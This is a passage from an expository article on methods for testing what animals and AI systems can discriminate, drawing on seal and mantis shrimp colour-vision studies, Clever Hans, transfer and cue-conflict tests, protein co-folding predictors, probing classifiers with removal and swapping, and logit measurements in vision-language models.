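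| First set, blue brighter | Blue | Blue | Blue, less reliably | Blue in 90% |
| First set, blue darker | Blue | Green, but with low contrast | Green | Blue in 51% |
| New set, blue brighter | Blue | Blue | Nearly random | Mostly blue |
| New set, blue darker | Blue | Green | Green | Mostly green |

The 51% score is slightly puzzling. Harbour seals can notice brightness differences of 14%, so Nick could presumably see that green was brighter in those pairs. A seal that always chose the brighter disc would have scored below 50%. He may have learned to respond only to a strong contrast. In a final control, the researchers showed him pairs of greys with the same rod contrasts and rewarded him for choosing the brighter one. He scored about the same as he had on the coloured pairs, so brightness alone can account for his scores on the coloured pairs.

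### A seal that called blue and green the same

Nick's failure to learn the colour doesn't prove that he couldn't see it. Choosing by brightness earned him about 70% of the available fish on the first set, so he had little reason to look for a better rule.

The researchers therefore tested Luca, a seal who had already learned to touch a target if two pictures matched and to keep still for five seconds if they didn't. In earlier work, he had applied this rule to unfamiliar pictures that differed in shape, brightness or pattern. If he could see colour, he should treat a blue picture and a green one as different.

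First, the colours had to be equally bright to Luca. In a separate task, he picked the brighter of a coloured disc and a grey one. The researchers found the intensities of blue and green at which he chose the coloured disc half the time. They then compared blue directly with green, and the results agreed with the matches to grey. Because they matched brightness using Luca's choices, they didn't have to assume which receptors he used.

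In the main test, Luca responded "same" to 76% of pairs with identical colours and to 74% of pairs with one blue and one green picture. In the same sessions he judged grey shapes correctly 80% of the time, which shows that he still understood the task and was paying attention. With "different" counted as the response, his d′ was about 1.7 for the shapes and 0.06 for the colours. Inattention is also unlikely because a "same" response required him to move, and the researchers would have recorded "different" if he had lost interest and stayed put.

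Luca's failure is much stronger evidence than Nick's, but it still has limits. Luca saw only 50 pairs of each kind, so the test could have missed a weak sensitivity to colour that made him respond "different" up to about 19 percentage points more often to the blue-green pairs than to the matching ones. The researchers also tested him only in dim light. Electrical recordings from seals' eyes showed no sign of the cones contributing in much brighter light, so colour vision is unlikely in those conditions too, but nobody has run the behavioural test in them.

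### Why earlier tests probably misled

The brightness steps between the grey cards in the earlier studies of fur seals and sea lions were probably too large. Suppose two neighbouring greys differ in brightness by 40%. A colour between them can differ from each by about 23%, which is more than the 14% that a harbour seal can notice. A colour-blind seal could then recognise the coloured card by its brightness.

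Scholtyssek and colleagues think this is what happened, because fur seals and harbour seals are better at judging brightness than the earlier researchers had assumed. In a test on a dolphin, the researchers matched the brightness of the colours carefully, but they worked outdoors, where changing daylight would have upset the match.

The failure of three sea lions in one study to tell red from grey is also hard to reconcile with colour vision. All three could tell blue from grey, and two could tell green from grey. An animal that compared signals from its rods and cones should have most trouble with certain greens, which stimulate both receptors as grey does. It should easily tell red from grey, because red stimulates the cones much more than the rods.

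### Right answers from unintended rules

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answered questions by tapping his hoof. According to Mitchell, people first suspected his trainer of a hoax, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when the person's expression changed. Hans could read these expressions even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

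Sending the trainer away ruled out cheating by him or her, but the animal could still see the other questioners' faces. An AI system has no questioner's face to watch, but the program that runs the test may reveal the answer in another way. If a simulator gives an agent a list of objects and always puts the rewarded one first, the agent can choose correctly without using colour. The experimenter can prevent this by creating the scenes with a program that has no record of which colour is rewarded, and scoring the choices with another.

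The chimpanzees memorised 17 rules for matching pictures, such as "after this sample, choose that picture". An animal has to tell the pictures apart to follow such a rule, so their high scores were sound evidence of discrimination, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that they understood matching. Clever Hans's taps, by contrast, weren't even evidence that he could distinguish one sum from another.

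Whether an animal memorises its examples or learns a general rule can depend on how many examples it sees. Pigeons trained on a small set of pictures memorised them, but with larger sets they used a rule. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned to judge whether two photographs matched. After training on many photographs, they did very well on new ones. A network can memorise far more pictures than a pigeon can, so a large training set gives less assurance that the network has learned a rule.

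### Testing with new stimuli

A *transfer test* presents new stimuli after training to find out which feature the subject learned to use. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a blue square and avoid a yellow one. The experimenter can test whether it learned the colour as follows:

1. Freeze the agent's weights so that it can't learn during the test. With an animal, the usual way to limit learning is to leave out the reward on test trials.
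2. Make new pairs that keep the colours but change something else, such as a blue triangle and a yellow triangle.
3. Make other pairs without the colours, such as a black square and a black triangle, to find out what else the agent learned.
4. Mix the new pairs with familiar ones, to check that the agent still performs the original task.
5. Score each new pair separately, because an average can hide a failure on some of them.

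Skorupski and Chittka (2009), in *Is colour cognitive?*, describe an experiment with bees and wasps. The insects found food on a blue square but not on a yellow one. They then chose a blue triangle, so they had learned the colour. When offered a black square and a black triangle, they chose the square, so they had also learned the shape, even though both training cards were square and shape did not predict the reward.

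A subject may see new stimuli as similar to the ones it was trained on. In an experiment described in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, pigeons learned to match red and green, then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. This did not show that they had learned a general matching rule, because pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could have been applying what they had learned about the old colours. In a second experiment, pigeons were trained on a circle and a cross, then tested on red and green. Those colours were clearly new, but pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, so their rapid success was still weak evidence of a rule.

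Novelty can also make a subject fail. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons tend to fear unfamiliar things, and that their accuracy usually drops at first when new stimuli appear. A network has no fear, but an unfamiliar texture can disrupt its activations enough that it fails to make a distinction it normally makes. To check for this, the experimenter can put the same texture on an easy pair, such as black and white cards. If the agent fails that pair too, the texture probably caused the original failure.

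### Setting two cues against each other

A *cue-conflict test* separates two cues that have both predicted the reward. The experimenter trains the agent to choose a blue square over a yellow triangle, so that it can succeed by colour or by shape. The experimenter then swaps the shapes, offering a blue triangle and a yellow square. An agent that uses colour will choose the blue triangle, and one that uses shape will choose the yellow square.

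The conflict test shows which cue has more influence, but the agent may have learned the other one too. The experimenter therefore also tests colour alone, with a blue circle and a yellow circle, and shape alone, with a black square and a black triangle.

| Swapped pair | Colour alone | Shape alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the blue triangle | Succeeds | At chance | The agent learned to use colour only |
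| Chooses the blue triangle | Succeeds | Succeeds | It learned both, and colour has more influence |
| Chooses each about half the time | Succeeds | Succeeds | It learned both, and they have similar influence |
| Chooses each about half the time | At chance | At chance | It learned the exact combinations or another cue, or the new stimuli disrupted it |

Nick's new pairs worked as a conflict test whenever blue was the darker disc, because colour favoured one disc and brightness the other.

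Reinforcement learning agents have also relied on unintended cues. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in the game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to choose the gem, apparently going by colour rather than shape.

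Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this preference in 2023 by training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents found the goal using one particular colour channel. An agent that uses a single channel can't separate colour from brightness, so calling its behaviour a preference for colour is misleading. The preference could also change when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. A conflict test on one trained agent is therefore weak evidence about other agents of the same design.

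### Altered binding sites

Some of the most informative conflict tests on non-verbal systems involve *co-folding models*, which predict how a protein holds a small molecule, called a *ligand*. These models take the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand, and return a position for every atom. The ligand usually sits in a pocket called the binding site. If an experimenter changes the amino acids that line the pocket, the ligand may no longer fit, but the rest of the protein still resembles one that the ligand does fit.

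Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried this on the predictors AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, which cells use to carry energy. They replaced 11 amino acids in its binding site in three ways: with glycine, the smallest amino acid; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the site; and with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

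With glycine, all four predictors left ATP in essentially the same position. With phenylalanine, some shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside the pocket. Several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. With the dissimilar amino acids, the predictors again put ATP in the original site.

Masters and colleagues simulated the physical forces between the molecules to check what should have happened. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% with glycine, and 0% with either of the other changes. The glycine result is therefore poor evidence of a mistake, since a real pocket altered this way might still hold ATP. The results for the other two changes are much stronger evidence.

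The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in 78% of cases with the original protein. After the alterations, it was still that close in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of change. For each type of change, AlphaFold 3 still predicted more than half of the positions it had originally predicted correctly.

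These results show that AlphaFold 3 often fails to move the ligand when it should, but not that it can't distinguish the original pocket from the altered one, since its output changed in many cases. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 left ATP in a pocket where it no longer belonged, but they lined up part of it with one of the new amino acids in an arrangement that would be chemically favourable, so that amino acid must have affected their output.

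The same predictor can also be sensitive to one change and insensitive to another. When Masters and colleagues altered glucose by adding small chemical groups one at a time, Chai-1 moved it out of its pocket after the first addition. The researchers regard this as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one added group still stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have been too sensitive to the change.

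The inputs may be part of the explanation. Most of these predictors also receive data on related proteins, which their software finds by searching databases. Masters and colleagues think the search very probably returns the same proteins after a few amino acids have changed. Much of the input then stays the same and favours the original prediction. An experimenter could test this by withholding the related proteins and comparing the predictions for the original and altered sequences. If the ligand's predicted position now differs between the two, the predictor can use the altered amino acids when other inputs don't outweigh them.

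*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold 3 kept predicting the same shapes for 200 proteins with up to 40% of their amino acids changed, even when the changes should have made the proteins unstable. Another predictor, ESMFold, was more sensitive to the changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with structural changes measured in real proteins, which is better than relying on expected effects. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 predicted these changes about equally well, but both had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with large effects.

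Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. Bret and colleagues found that it did much better than earlier methods on the usual test, which is to separate molecules that bind from those that don't. But that test did not show that its classifications were insensitive to changes in key amino acids at the binding site, and sometimes even to replacing the whole protein with another.

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes some evidence in the other direction, from a conflict test that arose by accident. A public database had swapped one ligand's binding strengths for two proteins, and the incorrect values were in Boltz-2's training data. Xi Chen, who noticed the error, found that Boltz-2 didn't repeat it, and he argues that the model is learning physics. A model that had only memorised those entries would have reproduced the mistake. But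 this is a single ligand, and Boltz-2 may have inferred the correct values from similar molecules.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found signs of both physics and memorisation in Boltz-2. One test used a protein with two pockets. Given one drug, Boltz-2 put it in the first pocket with a probability of 99.97%. When Hasyim added a second drug that competes for that pocket, Boltz-2 put the first drug in the other pocket with a probability of 99.99%. Boltz-2 clearly responded to the second drug, and both arrangements agree with experiments. But both were also in its training data, so it could have memorised them.

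A stimulus that is new to one AI system may be in the training data of its successor. Masters and colleagues chose a structure of the protein MEK1 as a second test case because none of their four predictors had been trained on it. Three of the four kept its ligand in place after all three alterations, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to memorised examples. By the time Hasyim tested Boltz-2, the structure was old enough to be in that model's training data. The experimenter therefore has to check each model's training cut-off before calling an experiment a transfer test.

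### What a failure can mean

A failed test may mean that the difference between the stimuli never reached the network. The experimenter can check this by comparing the network's input arrays for each stimulus. The comparison has to cover every input because, in the protein predictors, for example, the amino acid sequence can change while the data on related proteins stay the same.

A system that receives the difference may still fail because it hasn't learned the task. Luca's shape trials ruled this out for him, and an experimenter can do the same for an agent by mixing easy pairs into the test. The easy pairs should require the same memory and movement as the hard ones, since problems with either can cause a failure. Mitchell gives the example of babies younger than about nine months, who don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't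 know the toy still exists. Many later researchers think they do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

The system may also have no incentive to use the difference. The experimenter can check this by calculating how much reward each simpler rule would earn. If an agent can get 95% of the reward by choosing the larger card, training gives it little reason to learn the colour as well.

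Finally, another cue may be more *salient*, meaning that the subject learns it more readily. Nick kept choosing by brightness even with pairs for which this earned no more rewards than guessing. Making a cue unreliable may not be enough, and the experimenter may have to remove it, as the researchers did for Luca by matching the colours. With an AI system, the experimenter can remove the cue and train a new copy from the same saved weights. If the new copy learns the distinction, the original failed because the other cue interfered with learning it.

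If a system still fails after all these checks, the experimenter can report an upper bound on its score. The bound applies to the copy tested, the training it received, and the response measured.

### What a pass leaves open

Even a pass with every confound removed can reflect very different abilities. In 2010 Almut Kelber and Daniel Osorio proposed four grades of colour vision:

- At the first grade, an organism compares signals from different light receptors to find a suitable environment, and may not have eyes that form images.
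- At the second, an animal sees objects and has inborn preferences for some colours, as when it looks for food or a mate.
- At the third, it can learn to associate any colour it can distinguish with a reward, as von Frisch's bees did with blue.
- At the fourth, colours have an appearance that the animal can organise, for example by grouping shades into categories or separating hue from saturation.

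Most of the experiments described so far test the second and third grades. Testing the fourth requires other methods, such as seeing how a subject sorts colours it can easily tell apart. Researchers know little about this grade in animals.

The boundary between the second and third grades is hard to apply to AI, because even a network's "inborn" preferences come from training. It may be more useful to ask whether an agent with frozen weights can still use its memory of recent experience to learn a new colour rule. If it can, it uses colour more flexibly than an agent that always approaches blue.

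Researchers disagree about where colour vision begins. *Toward a Mechanistic Understanding of Color Vision in Insects* (Song and Lee, 2018) distinguishes "true color vision", which works regardless of brightness, from fixed responses to certain wavelengths, which depend strongly on brightness. Skorupski and Chittka think discriminating wavelengths independently of brightness is necessary for colour vision but not sufficient. By the usual definition, plants that adjust their growth to the ratio of two kinds of red light and machines that sort fruit by its spectrum might both count as having colour vision. Skorupski and Chittka would also require the animal to see colour as a property of objects and to apply what it has learned to an object of another shape, as the bees did with the blue triangle.

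They also warn against treating a fixed response as proof that an animal lacks colour vision. In 1997 an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon with rapidly alternating red and blue frames caused seizures in 685 people in Japan, most of them children. A later study found that the effect depended on wavelength. A researcher who knew only about this reaction might conclude that humans respond automatically to certain wavelengths and don't see colour.

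Showing that a system understands something requires different evidence from showing that it can discriminate. A chimpanzee can tell pictures apart without grasping what matching means, and a protein predictor can put ATP in the right place without using the forces that hold it there. *Position* suggests using the word "functional" as animal researchers do, for behaviour that looks like a certain ability but whose mechanism is unknown. Adult meerkats, for example, give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional teaching" because they don't know whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, an experimenter could say that an agent functionally recognises enemies if it avoids them in a wide range of new scenes.

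Discrimination doesn't establish experience either. Some people lose their colour vision through brain damage and report seeing no colours at all. Skorupski and Chittka note that such patients can still detect the border between two areas that differ only in wavelength. These patients would pass some discrimination tests. A fruit-sorting machine would pass too, though hardly anyone thinks it experiences colour. *Color vision in insects* similarly says that researchers can measure which lights a fly or bee tells apart, but can't know how the insect perceives them.

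## Comparing behaviour with measurements inside the system

Teaching an agent to walk to coloured cards can be useful even when an experimenter can record its network's activations. The activations may differ between blue and grey without affecting what the agent does, so the internal measurement and the behavioural test can give different answers.

### Reading a distinction from activations

The usual tool is an internal classifier. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether one layer of a game-playing agent separates blue cards from grey ones. The experimenter runs several thousand frames through the frozen agent, half with a blue card and half with a grey one, and saves the layer's activations for each frame. If the layer produces 500 numbers, h₁ to h₅₀₀, the classifier computes

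s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀h₅₀₀ + b

and answers "blue" when s is above zero. Training adjusts only the classifier's weights, w, and the constant b. The experimenter then tests the classifier on frames with new backgrounds. The weights define a *direction* in the layer's activations, because shifting the activations in proportion to w raises s.

A score well above chance shows that the layer contains information about the difference, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, notes that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a low score weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer or in a form too complicated for the classifier to extract.

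A classifier's score on a network's activations should be compared with a baseline, the score a classifier gets from the raw input. If a classifier can tell blue from grey perfectly using the raw pixels, a perfect score on a later layer shows only that the network hasn't discarded the colour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this baseline with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained some classifiers to predict the agent's future moves from its activations, and others to predict them from the raw picture of the board, to see how much a classifier could work out by itself.

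A classifier can also memorise its examples, and random labels are again a useful check. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, used them to test classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from a network's activations. In their *control task*, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a classifier can learn the labels only by memorising the words. The classifier's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. If a classifier gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. Simple classifiers were more selective than complex ones with similar accuracy.

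*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task doesn't resemble the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation. The control is still a useful warning about powerful classifiers. For the coloured cards, the experimenter could give each background a random label and test on new frames with the same backgrounds.

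### Twelve receptor types and coarse colour vision

Mantis shrimps have about twelve types of colour receptor, while most people have three. Someone who knew only about the receptors would expect mantis shrimps to discriminate colours extremely well. Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested this with a behavioural experiment, published in *Science* in 2014. *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite* (Yong, 2014) describes how the researchers showed a mantis shrimp two optical fibres with different colours and gave it food for attacking the right one. They then made the wrong colour more and more similar to the right one.

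Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You've Been Told* reports that researchers trained four to seven mantis shrimp for the test, using ten colours. When the wavelengths were 50 to 100 nanometres apart, the animals chose correctly up to 80% of the time. When they were less than 25 nanometres apart, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The smallest difference the animals could detect was 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the wavelength, compared with 1 to 8 for people and 5 to 20 for honeybees.

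Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps, unlike other animals with colour vision, don't compare receptors with one another. Instead, the brain might recognise a colour from the pattern of active receptors, which would be fast but imprecise. If so, a pale colour should be hard to tell from grey, because both activate the receptors in similar patterns. But Streets, England and Marshall (2022) found in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* that mantis shrimps could tell both strong and pale colours from grey.

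Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, tested for receptor comparison more directly, using a grey-card test under coloured light. Under red light, a red object and a grey one both reflect mostly red, so they activate much the same receptors. An animal that only registers which receptors are active should confuse the two objects, while one that compares receptor responses may not.

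Each mantis shrimp learned to take a plastic cable tie that contained food and had a blue, green or red filter, and to ignore two ties with grey filters, which came in four shades. In the tests, the researchers used new ties without food and sometimes covered the tank with a tent of the trained colour. An animal that guessed would be right 33% of the time. The researchers trained 69 animals but analysed only the 20 whose scores stayed above 50% in natural light. A second experiment used other animals and dimmer coloured light.

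| Trained colour | Animals analysed, first experiment | Natural light | Coloured light | Dimmer coloured light, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 76% | 40% | 29% |
| Green | 8 | 71% | 76% | 59% |
| Red | 8 | 75% | 74% | 51% |

The green and red results suggest that mantis shrimps do compare signals from their receptors. Their failure with blue is weak evidence against this, because the researchers calculated that blue and grey contrasted very little under blue light, even for an animal that makes such comparisons. The species may also avoid strong blue when looking for food.

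Brightness is a possible confound. The four grey filters let through roughly 71%, 50%, 25% and 13% of the light, which are coarse steps for a grey-card test. Wang and Marshall say that studies with controlled brightness are still needed. But mantis shrimps in an earlier experiment couldn't learn to choose between greys by brightness, which makes brightness a less likely explanation.

Wang and Marshall suggest that mantis shrimps compare receptors in pairs and also recognise patterns. If the animals do compare receptors, it is even less clear why their colour discrimination is so coarse. In *High diversity of arthropod colour vision*, Yilmaz, Hempel de Ibarra and Kelber (2022) consider it an open question how mantis shrimps process colour.

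Mantis shrimps may also ignore a colour difference that they can see. *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* (Patel, Khil and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which animals of another species were trained to find food near a target such as a red triangle, with a green rectangle as the wrong choice. In tests, the animals chose the right shape more often than chance when the colours were the same, though the result was only just statistically significant. They didn't reliably choose the right colour when the shapes were the same. Mantis shrimps had learned to pick out red and green in earlier work, so these animals probably relied on shape because it was the more salient cue.

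An animal's receptors limit what it can discriminate, but only behaviour shows how much of their information it uses in a given task. Seals' rods and cones differ in a way that could support some colour vision, yet the seals tested showed no sign of it. Physiological measurements can also lead researchers to underestimate what an animal can discriminate. Rats, for example, told apart odours that produced nearly identical activity maps in their brains.

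### Robots that register an instruction but don't follow it

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four robot controllers that take in camera images and a typed instruction and return movements. In simulated scenes with six objects each, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object and left the scene unchanged. The controllers still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of them behaved similarly on real robots.

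Classifiers could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations of two of the controllers. This is not very surprising, because the classifiers read the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name had just appeared. The result does show that the controllers had not lost the name by that stage.

Language did affect the controllers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, one controller's success rate on another set of tasks fell from 98% to 12%. An experimenter who measured only which object the robots reached for would have concluded that instructions hardly matter, whereas task success alone would have suggested that instructions guide them.

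Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, asked whether robot controllers use the previous camera frame. In the small controller Octo, a simple model trained on the activations could partly reconstruct the previous scene at every layer after the first. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the simple model could have been relying on information about the current frame. After the researchers subtracted everything the current frame could predict, almost nothing remained. Experimenters who read one property from a network should check whether a correlated property explains the result.

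Liao and Cao also replaced the previous frame's activations with those from another scene and measured how far the robot's planned movement shifted. On a scale where 1 means full dependence on the previous frame, the effect at the first layer was 0.36 normally and 0.48 when the current frame was blacked out. By the middle of the network it was below 0.05 in both cases, although the previous scene could still be read from the activations there. These results suggest that Octo relies more on the previous frame when the current one is missing. Liao and Cao's conclusion that it uses the past only as a fallback is too strong, because the swap also had some effect in normal conditions.

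Language models show the same kind of gap between behaviour and internal measurements. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a classifier identified the right answer from a model's final layer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

Information that a classifier can read from inside a system often does guide behaviour, however. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the plans earlier researchers read from a Sokoban agent affected how it played. A classifier's score alone is not enough to distinguish that agent from the robots that ignored the newly named object.

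### Altering the activations and repeating the test

To find out whether an agent uses the information, the experimenter can remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. For the blue and grey cards, the steps are:

1. Measure how often the frozen agent chooses the blue card, and train a classifier to read the card's colour from one layer.
2. Scale the classifier's weights to a total length of 1, giving ŵ, and remove that direction from the activations: h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ. The original classifier can now read nothing.
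3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations. If it can still read the colour, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new classifier beats chance.
4. Let the agent act with all these directions removed, and repeat the behavioural test.
5. Repeat it again with the same number of random directions removed, because any large deletion can damage a network.
6. Test the agent on an easy pair, such as black and white cards, with the colour directions removed. If it fails this pair too, it may have lost a more general ability.

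Experimenters often skip the third step, which is to train a new classifier after the removal. Yuhang Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y). If the classifier reads the first copy, removing the direction it uses leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can read the second copy perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the layer still contains y.

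This happened in small networks trained on simple tracking tasks. In a task about nested brackets, removing one direction lowered a network's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new classifier still scored 100%. In two other tasks, the networks depended on the information even though removing one direction lowered their accuracy by less than 5%. Removing up to 100 of the layer's 128 directions, chosen as in step 3, eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine out of ten cases, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. In many cases, a new classifier could still read some of the information when the removal stopped.

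The weights of a classifier don't show what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a language model's activations into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the classifier and the model changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the classifier changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. Every changed answer was still "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken the model.

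Swapping activations is an alternative to removing them. The experimenter runs the agent on a frame with two grey cards and replaces the activations at one card's position with those from a frame that had a blue card there. If the agent uses these activations to find the blue card, it should walk to the grey card at that position. It is best to write down such predictions beforehand. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) specifies in advance which swaps should redirect a robot's reach to another object and which should not.

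Huang and Chang (2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) used swaps to study an image network that counts black shapes. The network divides each picture into patches. One test picture contained only a square, and the other contained the same square and a rectangle, so the correct counts were one and two. The researchers copied the activations of the square's patch from the two-shape picture into the same patch of the one-shape picture.

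Swapping patches in the middle layers changed the network's answer from one to two, although a classifier could read the count only poorly from those patches. In the final layers, a classifier could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but the swap had no effect. How easily a classifier could read the count from a layer was therefore a poor guide to whether the network used it there.

An effect after a swap is not conclusive either. Yuhang Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an alteration can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Using both removal and swapping is safer, since removing information from a dormant pathway shouldn't affect normal behaviour.

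### When the two kinds of result agree or conflict

The experimenter may find a difference in behaviour, in the activations, in both or in neither.

| Does behaviour differ? | Can a classifier read the difference? | What to conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The system discriminates, and the layer contains relevant information | Remove or swap that information to see whether the behaviour depends on it |
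| No | Yes | The information reached the layer but didn't noticeably affect this response | Check the baselines, then try another response, a situation where the difference matters, or training |
| Yes | No | The system discriminates, but the classifier missed the information, or a confound produced the response | Recheck the stimuli, then try other layers and a more flexible classifier |
| No | No | There is no evidence of discrimination, and there are several possible reasons | Compare the input arrays, test an easy pair with both methods, and report upper bounds |

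The second row describes the robots that ignored the newly named object and vision encoders that outperform the chat models built on them. In such cases, it is more careful to report which layer contained the information and which response failed to reflect it than to say that the system "knows" the difference but doesn't act on it.

In the third row, the behavioural result should normally take priority, because a well-controlled difference in output is enough to show that the system received the information. In one of Yuhang Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new classifier's accuracy to chance, but the network still solved its task. The network may have kept the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

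### Does internal access make behavioural tests unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on internal measurements is that they can prove a system cannot distinguish two stimuli, if both produce identical activations at a stage that all information must pass through. Behavioural trials can only put an upper bound on the system's score. A classifier trained on the activations also works when the system has no useful response to measure, and the system doesn't have to learn a task first.

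Exact matches are rare outside the input software and the first few layers, and a classifier's score can't show whether the system uses the information the classifier reads. The removal and swapping experiments can show this, but they measure a change in the system's output, so they are behavioural tests with an extra manipulation and need the same controls for confounds and chance.

Only behaviour shows that a system uses information, but a behavioural test shows this only under the conditions tested. Someone who tested Octo only with a clear view of the scene would have underestimated how much it can depend on the previous frame. Finding unused information inside a system is a good reason to test it in situations where that information would help.

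## Checking the method on models that can also be asked

An experimenter can compare what a language model says when asked about a difference with how its output shifts when the difference is present. Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, allow the same comparison for visual differences. The answers and the measured shifts often disagree, and the shifts usually reveal more, so a non-verbal system's inability to answer is a less serious loss than it would be if the two always agreed.

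### Asking a model and measuring it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) made the comparison with English text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". An experimenter can read the two probabilities directly or ask the model which word is more likely to come next.

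Across six models and four tasks, the direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two agreed less as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. On grammar questions, models did better when they saw both sentences of a pair together than when they judged each alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Their models, from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, are now outdated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. But a question still tests both whether the model registers a difference and whether it can report it.

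Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, measured visual decisions directly. Their models judged which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. Before a model answers, it gives each possible answer a score called a *logit*. The researchers subtracted one logit from the other:

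LD = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

The sign of LD shows which answer the model chooses, and the magnitude of LD shows how strongly the model favours that answer. LDs of 0.1 and 5 both indicate answer A, but they correspond to probabilities of about 52% and 99%.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, choices followed a smooth psychometric function on all three tasks. Among equally difficult trials, the model was more likely to be correct when LD was larger. As the trials became easier, LD grew on correct trials and shrank on errors, a pattern that researchers also find in people and animals deciding from noisy evidence. Three other models gave similar results, with one partial exception.

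The logits also showed biases that would distort a simple tally of answers. According to Qwen's fitted curve, the model answered "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the two circles were the same size. The lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger for the model to choose the two answers equally often. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues kept swapping the response letters for left and right, so that a preference for a letter wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a side.

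They then showed Qwen its own answers to the contrast questions and told it to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers, so it was good at identifying its most reliable answers. But 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct, far above the 60% threshold. Treating a withheld answer as a sign of low confidence would therefore have greatly underestimated the model's accuracy.

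### What gets lost between the encoder and the answer

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to encoders alone and to the complete models built on them. One task shows a picture with one dot and a second picture of the same scene, in different light or from another angle, with four dots, and asks which of the four marks the same spot as the first. To test the encoder, the researchers compared its activations at the first dot with those at each of the four and counted the closest match as its choice. They asked the complete model to choose a dot by letter, then asked again with a blank image in place of the pictures.

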